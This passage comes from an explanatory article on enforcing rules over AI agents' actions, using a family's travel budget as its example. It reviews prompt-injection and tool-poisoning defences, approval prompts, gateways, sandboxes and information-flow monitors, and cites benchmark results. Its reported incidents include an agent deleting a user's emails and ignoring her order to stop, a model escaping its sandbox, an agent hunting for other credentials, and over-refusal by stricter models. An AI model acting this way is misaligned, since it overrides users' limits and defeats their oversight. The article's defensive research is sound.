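| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy | 372 rules | The code compiles and passes style checks and tests | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 requirements | The policy allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 66.0% | 89.0% |
| Habib and colleagues | 714 sentences | The researchers judge that the rules match the sentence | 83.9–90.3% | 95.7% |

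The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different material and standards. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also counted cases where the model returned no usable code as failures. These cases leave a gap in the policy but don't add a wrong rule.

A mistranslated rule is more dangerous when it looks correct. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe translations that drop a condition such as "for their team", or change "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. For the family, "the parent who made a booking may cancel it" could become "any parent may cancel any booking". With a single prompt, the model correctly translated 37.5% of the rules that forbid something. The new method, which first breaks each sentence into parts such as who, what and under which condition, correctly translated 87.5%.

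Habib and colleagues catch such errors by having a program write each rule back as an English sentence and a language model check whether the original sentence states that rule. This check and a few simpler ones sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person and found 26 of the 31 errors. Structural tests in their previous system, which checked only whether the policy was well formed, had caught 9.2% of planted errors.

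The remaining errors add up over a long policy. If each sentence has a 95.7% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a policy of 20 sentences has only about a 42% chance of being entirely correct. If a person corrects every flagged error, the chance rises to about 87%.

Vatsa and colleagues instead settle the meaning before a model writes the policy. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves small statements of what each sentence requires. A program combines them into a "floor" of requests that the policy must allow and a "ceiling" on what it may allow. The family's floor might include refundable rooms that fit the remaining budget, and its ceiling would exclude anything that takes the total past 2,000 euros. A verifier then checks the finished policy against both for every possible request, but it can't catch a misreading that the reviewer has approved. All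 19 completed policies that differed from the reference policy had passed verification, because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something that the reference policy refused.

A rule can also be too strict. In tests with an open model, Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline's customer service agent and in 7 of 53 for a shop's. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. A program could find defects like this by comparing each rule with the list of tools. It couldn't detect that a phone company's rule reversed the original policy, which required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The researchers found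 this error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

With the repaired rules, the share of actions that broke the airline's policy, among those that changed something, fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and task success held steady or improved. For the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

These results don't show that translation is reliable in general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published a few months before the study by Habib and colleagues, found no method with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The 4.3% that Habib and colleagues report is for a narrower task, filling in a fixed template from statements about access. Palumbo and colleagues, whose policies use the logic language Datalog, also warn that translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee.

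The family could avoid translation by choosing from ready-made rules, but people don't always choose firm ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action, but the share of actions beyond the agent's task that they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. In this group, 148 such actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them when asked. How well an "ask" rule protects the family therefore depends on how well its members judge each request.

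### What to do with "a suitable hotel"

Some sentences are too vague to translate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes rules that software can verify from those that depend on unexplained adjectives such as "private" or "necessary". "Suitable" is another such adjective. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written policies, excludes words like "reasonable" from its rules and requires criteria that two people would apply the same way. Such agreement is hard to get. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people judging whether agents had followed a written policy gave the same answer only 65% to 74% of the time.

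The same study recommends turning each clause into a condition that a program can check, and keeping whatever remains open to interpretation separate. The family might define "suitable" as four beds, free cancellation until the day before and at most a kilometre from the station. The assistant would judge "on a quiet street" from reviews, outside the program. If it judges badly, the family gets a noisy room, but one that it can afford and cancel. A drawback of the checkable conditions is that they exclude a lovely hotel 1.1 kilometres from the station.

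Precise rules can still leave gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several kinds, including situations no rule covers and clear rules that contradict each other. Another kind occurs when the policy doesn't state whether two rules can apply in sequence. For example, the family might allow one upgrade per booking and let the assistant rebook a room, without deciding whether it may upgrade the room again after rebooking. It's worth looking for these gaps before the trip, because the program will apply whichever reading its author happened to code.

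### Contracts that can't foresee everything

Even the most careful drafting may leave gaps. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) write that contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". A complete contract would specify what to do in every circumstance, which *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls a complete contingent contract. Twenty yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trains are running or a child is ill, have more than a million possible combinations of answers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same problem in the objectives developers give AI systems, which leave out things people care about.

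People can follow incomplete instructions because laws and shared norms fill the gaps. A travel agent told to find a cheap room knows not to book one in a building that has just had a fire. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI that can use such norms to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

If AI makes long contracts cheap to write, as in Bryan's example of a 20,000-page one, the gaps would shrink, but the contracts still couldn't cover events that nobody imagined.

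A better reply is that a constraint only has to mark what the assistant must not do, not describe the right action in every situation. A policy that blocks whatever it doesn't expressly permit also covers actions its author never thought of. It would block a car rental that no rule mentions, but not the fire-damaged hotel, because it permits hotel bookings and its author didn't foresee the reason against this one. Blocking an action can also be wrong. If the last train is cancelled at midnight and the only free room would bring the total to 2,050 euros, the cap prevents the assistant from booking it and the family has to stay in the station.

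Someone can instead have the power to make exceptions. AgenticRei gives it to a named authority, and strangers making a deal could jointly appoint an expert. The family could keep that power for itself, but the people in Yan's study approved many actions they had never asked for. A second cap would limit the damage from such approvals. The assistant could ask to exceed 2,000 euros, but the program would block any total above 2,200 even if the family said yes.

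## Choosing where to check the agent's actions

A program that caps the family's trip at 2,000 euros can run in different places. The family could instead trust the model to obey the cap, or approve each booking by hand. These options differ in the information available for each, who can change them, and how an action could get past them.

| Where the check happens | Information available | Who can change it | How an action gets past it | Cost |
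|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training and instructions | Everything the agent has read, including the purpose of the task | The provider, and anyone whose text reaches the model | Prompt injection or bad judgement | Little per action, but some legitimate requests refused |
| A person who approves | What the prompt displays, plus what the person already knows | Whoever designs the prompt | Habit, haste or missing context | Time and attention for every decision |
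| A gateway in front of the tools | The tool, the amount and the recipient | Whoever runs the gateway | Any route that avoids the gateway | A short delay, and upkeep for each tool |
| The operating system or a sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The machine's administrator | A flaw in the sandbox, or harm through a permitted connection | Configuration for each new capability |
| The holder of passwords and keys | Which account the agent wants to use | The account's owner | A spare key, or one with too much power | Issuing, narrowing and revoking keys |
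| The merchant | The current price, the stock and the order | The merchant | A purchase the merchant is happy to make | Work for the merchant, and some lost sales |
| Trusted hardware | Whatever the software it protects can see | Whoever supplies the policy, but not the cloud company | Physical attacks, or a bad policy | Special chips and slower agents |

### Trusting the model

The best argument for relying on the model is that it can follow the purpose of an unwritten rule. A budget check would let the agent book a hotel that just had a fire, but a model that has read about the fire can choose another. Training also works where no software checks the agent's actions, such as when it fills in an unfamiliar form.

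Current models rarely break rules. In the system card (safety report) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts one group of unwanted actions at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of the model's own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios each run ten times. Without added safeguards, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

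A low rate is an average over the situations tested or monitored, and an attacker can look for others. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the model in use. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.09% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 59%.

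How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models do far better, but the setting still matters for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.

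Stricter training can also make a model refuse too much. Claude Sonnet 5 turns down malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it also refuses more legitimate ones.

Instructions to the agent are even weaker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

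### Asking a person

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

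The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, people who reviewed each of 18 actions blocked about 6 percentage points more of the agent's overreach than an automated reviewer. That gap could easily be chance, but it suggests that people can be useful reviewers when the prompts are few and in plain language.

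Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

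Better approval prompts help reviewers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from raw invoices.

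| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts around the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description.

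"This room brings the trip to 2,015 euros, 15 over your limit" would be a better prompt for the family than "Book this room for 590 euros?", but software that can calculate the overrun can also block the booking. It makes more sense to ask the family about matters software can't settle, such as whether a non-refundable room is worth the risk. People seem to pay attention to such choices. When Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject 39% of the plans.

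### A gateway and its blind spots

A gateway is a program that receives every tool call and forwards only those the policy allows. Yan built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the gateway discovers a tool, a language model reads its description and labels it with consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model's labels matched human labels for the main action 90% of the time and for the complete set of actions 69% of the time. The labels describe the tool, not the individual call, so they would show that a booking tool spends money but not that a particular room costs 590 euros. To enforce the family's cap, a gateway must also read the amount in each call.

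The tool's description may itself contain malicious instructions, an attack called "tool poisoning". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. The family's gateway should therefore take its labels from someone other than the tool's author.

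Anthropic's classifier is a gateway that uses a trained model to judge each call. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A hijacked agent therefore can't argue that the user has already approved a deletion, and text on a malicious web page can't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up a booking number or invented it.

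The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, so a slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4%, but in a set of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by the user's consent. This could happen to the family if they said "sort out the hotel" and the assistant cancelled a room they wanted to keep.

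A gateway can't check actions that bypass it. Many programmers let their agents run any Python command without asking for approval, and a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic's software suspends these broad permissions while the classifier is on, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such permissions will always be incomplete.

### Sandboxes, keys and merchants

The operating system can block some of those routes. A script in any language needs the operating system to open a file or connect to a website, and a sandbox uses this to confine the agent to certain folders and sites. It could keep the agent from reading the family's passport scans. But if it allows a booking site, it usually can't check the details of a purchase, such as whether a room costs 590 or 5,900 euros, because the connection is encrypted.

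Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. They can have flaws too. During outside testing, an Anthropic partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Keeping passwords and card numbers away from the agent is a more direct defence. Suppose a separate service stores the family's card number and adds it only to bookings that the gateway has approved. The assistant can still open a browser and find the hotel's payment form, but it has no card number to type in. Payment networks can add a further check by setting limits on the card itself.

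This works only if the agent can't find another key. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent whose login failed began searching files and settings for other credentials instead of asking permission. A key can also grant too much access. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account, and the classifier stopped it. For the family, such a key might be a travel login that can both read old bookings and make new ones.

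The hotel is the last place where software can block the booking. Its system has the current price and the number of free rooms, which the family's software may have wrong. But it has no record of what the family has spent on trains, and a hotel has little reason to reject a customer who is paying too much. So its checks are better at catching outdated orders than at protecting the family's budget.

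### Protecting the policy program with hardware

If the assistant runs in the cloud, the family also depends on the cloud company, because anyone who controls its computers could alter the policy or read the family's data. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that uses special processors to prevent this.

Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, a section of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud company can't read it. Omega divides this section into three levels of privilege. A small monitor runs at the highest level and controls the others. The policy engine and the software that manages the agents run at the middle level, and the agents run at the lowest. An agent can't read or change the memory of the levels above it and has no network connection of its own, so it must send each tool call through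 the policy engine.

The family would still need to know that the computer is running this software and not an altered copy. As each component loads, Omega computes a digital fingerprint of it, and the processor signs a report that ties the fingerprints to genuine hardware. The user's software compares the fingerprints with the expected values before sending any data. This procedure is called attestation. Bodea and colleagues used a proof-checking tool to verify the attestation protocol, assuming that the hardware works correctly.

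They also tested Omega's policies against five kinds of attack. In one, hidden text told the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a policy limiting the agent to one purchase blocked the second. About 98% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. However, stopping the attacks that altered a money transfer relied on a user refusing to confirm the transfer, and the experiments with approval prompts suggest that real users would often confirm it.

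Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, while the model took 1.67 seconds to answer. The whole system was 7% slower per step than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs.

The tested prototype did not yet include the hardware separation between privilege levels. The experiments therefore show that the policies block attacks, but they don't show that the hardware stops a hijacked agent from tampering with the policy engine. The design also does not address physical attacks or side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing. Even a complete version would prove only which policy was running, so the policy itself could still be wrong.

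### When the cost is known too late

A well-placed check can still fail if the cost of an action isn't known beforehand. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) studies this problem for the cost of running agents. It describes a company whose two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of 47,000 dollars.

An agent contract limits resources such as time, tool calls and tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and its provider charges for. Ye and Tan distinguish soft from hard enforcement. In soft enforcement, the prompt includes the agent's remaining budget, which the agent may ignore. In hard enforcement, a program outside the agent adds up the agent's usage after each action and stops the agent when it reaches the limit.

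An agent can overrun even the hard limit, because the program can count the tokens a model call used only after the call returns. Suppose an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens has used 35,000. The program allows another call, the model reasons at length, and the call uses 21,000. The agent stops at 56,000, the same total that one agent with this budget reached in Ye and Tan's tests.

A program can prevent this by setting aside the most tokens a call could use before making it. To do so, it counts the tokens it will send and caps the length of the reply. If 5,000 tokens remain and it needs to send 3,000, it caps the reply at 2,000. The model may reach that cap before it finishes.

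An agent that hires others must divide its budget among them, as in the system by Tripathi and colleagues. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. In 50 trials with teams of three agents, the budgets handed out never exceeded the total.

In a separate test on 70 programming problems, agents with contracts used 90% fewer tokens than agents without. Those with contracts solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agents with contracts received budget reminders as well as hard limits, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

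### Two bookings at the same moment

A hotel room has a price before the assistant books it, so the family's software can check the cost in advance. The check can still go wrong if two happen at once, as with the two 650-euro rooms (up to 669.50 euros each with fees), which were both checked against the same 1,300 euros of commitments. The outcome depends on when the program records the first booking.

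| Step | The program checks first and records later | The program checks and reserves together |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Reads 1,300, calculates 1,969.50, allows it | Reads 1,300, allows it, raises commitments to 1,969.50 |
| Second request | Still reads 1,300, calculates 1,969.50, allows it | Reads 1,969.50, calculates 2,639, refuses it |
| Most the family could owe | 2,639 euros | 1,969.50 euros |

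Both checks in the middle column calculated correctly, but the second used an outdated total. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study devoted to this problem in language-model agents. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, later work found it in ten open-source browser agents, where it arises because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

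Reserving the money prevents the double booking only if no other request can come between the check and the reservation. Databases can guarantee this by making the second request wait until the first has finished. Every program that can spend the family's money must also use the same record. If one parent's phone and the other's laptop each kept their own total, both could still approve a room.

The program has to release the money reserved for failed bookings, or they would gradually use up the budget. It can do this when the hotel confirms that it has refused or cancelled the booking. If the hotel doesn't answer, the program should keep counting the booking against the budget, as *Agenra* does, even though this may prevent it from booking another room.

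A reservation doesn't stop the price from changing. Suppose the program reserves 669.50 euros, and the hotel then raises the room price to 690. With fees, the family could owe 710.70, bringing the total to 2,010.70. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, proposes a second check by the merchant, just before the purchase takes effect. The merchant's approval lists the facts it depended on, such as the price, the stock and the buyer's spending limit. The merchant's software compares these with the current facts. If any have changed, the approval is void and the purchase needs a new one.

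Sfiris tested this with seven actions, including purchases, that were valid at first, then changed a relevant fact in each. The second check stopped all seven. In a separate test without that check, a checkout with an outdated price went through. These were small, artificial cases written by the system's designer, and none involved simultaneous requests. Two rechecks running at the same time could both read 1,300 euros, so the family needs the reservation as well.

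The price can also change in the brief gap between the recheck and the booking, unless the hotel's system confirms the price and makes the booking in a single step. The family's software can't control that, but it can include a maximum price of 669.50 euros in the request. If the hotel's system supports such a limit, it will refuse the booking at any higher price.

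## Checking actions against what the agent has already seen and done

Checking a booking's price requires only current facts, but some rules depend on the agent's history. Suppose the family's assistant asks to email a hotel. The email is probably harmless if the assistant has read only the family's request, but if it has just opened the family's passport scans and a web page written by a stranger, the email could be an attempt to steal the scans. A payment of 590 euros is fine if the account number came from the hotel's verified record, but suspicious if the number came from an email that arrived this morning.

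Ordinary permissions can't separate these cases, because an agent that may read files and send email can also leak a file. Inspecting the agent's tools before installing them isn't enough either. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail tool that sends whatever text the model supplies. Two versions of the tool have identical code, but one comes with written instructions to fill in a fixed template and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. The paper proves that if the evidence available beforehand looks the same for a safe tool and a leaking one, a sound gate can't exempt either from checks at execution time.

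### A rule with four inputs

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express such rules as a function:

*policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation) = probability of a violation*

The path lists the steps the agent has completed, with the input and output of each. The organisation's state holds facts that no single agent's path contains. The function must always return the same result for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

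A list of permissions uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule that requires a person's approval before any external email also needs a record of the earlier steps, to check whether anyone has approved. Other rules need a record shared between agents. For example, a bank may keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If an advisory agent reads a deal file and later hands a task to a trading agent, both have permission for what they do, so software can block the handover only if a shared record shows that the first agent has read the file.

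The software can usually store a few facts instead of the whole path, such as the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read, whether a person has approved, and how many steps the agent has taken. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, for example, only requires storing whether the agent has read a file.

Combining the probabilities is harder. Kaptein and colleagues multiply the chances that each policy is respected, so three policies that each put the risk at 20% give a combined risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. This is correct only if the risks are independent. If three rules all check for the same leak, the calculation counts it three times, and the software might block an email that none of the rules would block alone. The individual probabilities are also uncertain, because in the implementation the paper describes, they indicate how serious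 a concern is and nobody has yet compared them with real violation rates. The paper reports no experiments, but it notes that most rules organisations want are simple yes-or-no conditions, which avoid both problems.

### How FORGE decides about one email

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, enforces yes-or-no rules about an agent's history. It records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in an event graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the model writes a message, FORGE draws arrows to it from everything in the conversation the model received, because observing a single run isn't enough to determine which parts influenced the message.

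Suppose the family asks its assistant to check a hotel's arrival times. The assistant opens the hotel's web page, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the guests' passports to an outside address. It then opens a passport scan and asks to send an email to that address. Before the email goes out, FORGE draws these facts from the graph:

- The web page is untrusted input.
- The passport scan is sensitive input.
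- The proposed email goes to an outsider.
- The email depends on both the page and the scan.

The policy then derives further facts. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and it carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one. Because the rules refer to themselves, taint follows a chain of any length, for example from the page to a summary, from the summary to a saved note, and from the note to the email. The last rule blocks the leak:

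*Deny(action) if ExternalSend(action) and Tainted(action) and HasSecret(action)*

This rule would let the assistant email the scan to a hotel at the family's request if the assistant had read no untrusted text. It would also allow an email influenced by the web page if the assistant had opened nothing sensitive.

A graph is more precise than a log when several agents work at once. One agent might open a malicious page at 10:00 while another, which has had no contact with the first, sends an email at 10:01. The log shows the page before the email, but the graph has no arrow between them, so FORGE doesn't treat the email as tainted. FORGE also delays each decision until the graph includes everything that led to the action, because a missing arrow could hide the action's connection to a malicious page. When FORGE refuses an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something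 else.

The guarantee depends on complete mediation and on a record of every relevant influence. Code that opens its own low-level network connection would escape.

### When blocking an action helps

Palumbo and colleagues first tested the rule on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The agent had to summarise a document containing a fake "system update" with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a prompt against leaking information, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task every time. An older rule from military computing, which forbids reading files above one's clearance and writing to people below it, worked equally well. Five trials with a weak model show that the mechanism works, but provide little evidence of how often a current model would need it.

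The customer service tests were much larger. In τ²-Bench, one model plays a customer and another plays a service agent for an airline or a shop, who must follow a long written policy. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks four times with each of three models. The agents had the policy in their prompts in every run, and FORGE also enforced it in half of them.

| Model | Airline tasks completed without FORGE | With FORGE |
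|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% |

Blocking actions led to more success because agents could correct their mistakes. An agent about to add baggage the passenger hadn't requested, for example, received an explanation and could fix the booking. FORGE blocked something in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent completed the task in 52 of them. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in the 33 combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked at least one action, and stayed at 84.8% in the other 117. Gemini's small decline came entirely from combinations in which FORGE blocked nothing, so it was probably chance.

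On 114 shop tasks, the average score rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. But the benchmark misses some violations because it mostly checks the final state of the shop's records. In 17 shop runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs received full marks.

The checks themselves were fast. Even with 32 agents running at once, half of the decisions took less than a millisecond.

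Palumbo and colleagues also tried two rules in real products, without measuring error rates. In Microsoft's VS Code Copilot Chat, the agent could publish code only if a security scan had run since the last edit. In one run, the scan found a flaw that would have let outsiders tamper with a database. The agent fixed it, passed a new scan and published the code. The second rule was tried in OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose shared memory can carry private details from one conversation into another. When a manager asked whether a user named Alex was free, the draft reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress. FORGE blocked it, and the second draft gave only the free and busy times. A language model judged whether the reply revealed too much, so this rule, unlike the scan rule, can fail if the model misjudges a reply.

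### Labels on everything the agent reads

The best-known alternative to FORGE's graph is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts actions based on them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, FIDES. One label records whether data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if the parents and the travel agent may read the itinerary, and the parents and the hotel may read the passports, only the parents may read a document based on both.

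FIDES then applies two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. A policy can require either or both.

The first rule stops prompt injection but is very strict for an ordinary agent, because one untrusted web page taints the whole conversation. After reading a hotel's page, the family's assistant couldn't book any hotel, even one the family had named. *Ghost in the Agent (2026)* calls this spread "label creep" and mentions a remedy, passing on only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the model's output. Its own system, NeuroTaint, also looks for indirect influence and for influence that returns later through the agent's memory. However, it audits completed runs, so it can find leaks but can't prevent them.

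Palumbo and colleagues reduce the problem by checking the origin of each detail in an action. Their provenance rules ask three main questions:

- Does the destination, such as an email address, come from the user's request or a trusted record?
- Did the user ask for this kind of effect, such as a deletion or a payment? Only the original request counts, so a web page can't supply consent.
- Did the user choose this particular target?

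The last question is difficult when the user describes the target instead of naming it. If the request is to delete the largest file, FORGE works out which file in the listing is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. But after the deletion, the second-largest file becomes the largest, and a hijacked agent could read the listing again to justify deleting that one too. FORGE therefore refuses the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing the agent has seen.

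### The price of fewer attacks

Palumbo and colleagues compared both sets of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They tested each defence five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which alone had cut the attack success rate from 25.2% to 14.1%.

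| Added defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't need | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column leaves out attempts that FORGE blocked. AgentDojo counts some of those as successes, which would raise the two lowest figures to 0.6% and 0.9%. Under either count, the difference in security between the two sets of rules could be due to chance, but the provenance rules let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks.

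In all ten attacks that got past the provenance rules, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check because no tool call is involved. Without the repeated request, three more attacks succeeded by making the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The dates matched the user's request, but the user had also set a maximum price, which the policy didn't cover. A separate budget check would fill that gap for the family.

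Even the provenance rules lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 21 percentage points. Most of that drop seems to come from blocked actions that the agent couldn't work around. FORGE blocked at least one action in 151 of the 485 harmless runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. In the airline tests, a blocked action usually meant the agent had made a mistake it could correct, but in AgentDojo it often meant the task itself required something the policy forbade.

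Costa and colleagues found the same cause behind FIDES's failures. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file taints the conversation, so the system blocks the payment. An injected instruction to make a payment also arrives in a file, so a rule based only on trust can't allow the legitimate payment and block the injected one. If the family tells its assistant to follow the instructions in a campsite's email, someone has to decide whether to trust that email.

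### Acting on text without reading it

FIDES avoids some of this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns an untrusted email, the software stores it under a name, and the planning model receives only the name. If the family wants the email forwarded to a grandparent, the model can pass the name to the mail tool without reading the contents. If the task needs a summary, a second model with no access to tools can write one, and the software stores it the same way. The attacker's text may still corrupt the summary, but it can't change the plan.

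Some plans depend on what the text says, for example whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can then restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so the answer can't contain an injected instruction. An attacker might still cause the model to give the wrong answer. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

In those tests, also on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, enforcing the policies stopped every attack that would have violated them. Averaged over the four kinds of task, an ordinary agent completed 84% of harmless tasks without the policies and 42% with them, while FIDES's own planner completed 50% with them. Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's rules to an ordinary agent without this planner, so their 33.2% understates the full system's performance. On travel tasks, FIDES's completion rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with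 OpenAI's o1, which made fewer mistakes with the stored names.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. It takes the plan from the user's trusted request, so untrusted data can't change which steps the agent follows (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025, *Progent*). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner may choose to read a stored text and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. An assistant with a fixed plan could look up a room and book it, but it would struggle with "read the hotel's reply and deal with whatever they need", because the steps depend on the reply.

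Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from such defences at up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it counts a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent and treats everything the unprotected agent does as approved. Many products ask the user for approval before consequential actions, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. Kolluri and colleagues therefore also measure how many approvals an agent needs.

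Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole text. If an email asks for ten actions, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. Compared with FIDES, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without help and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts assume that the user answers correctly. A user who vouches for an email also vouches for any instruction hidden in it, so one careless answer could do more damage than it would with separate approvals.

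### Starting from what the user asked for

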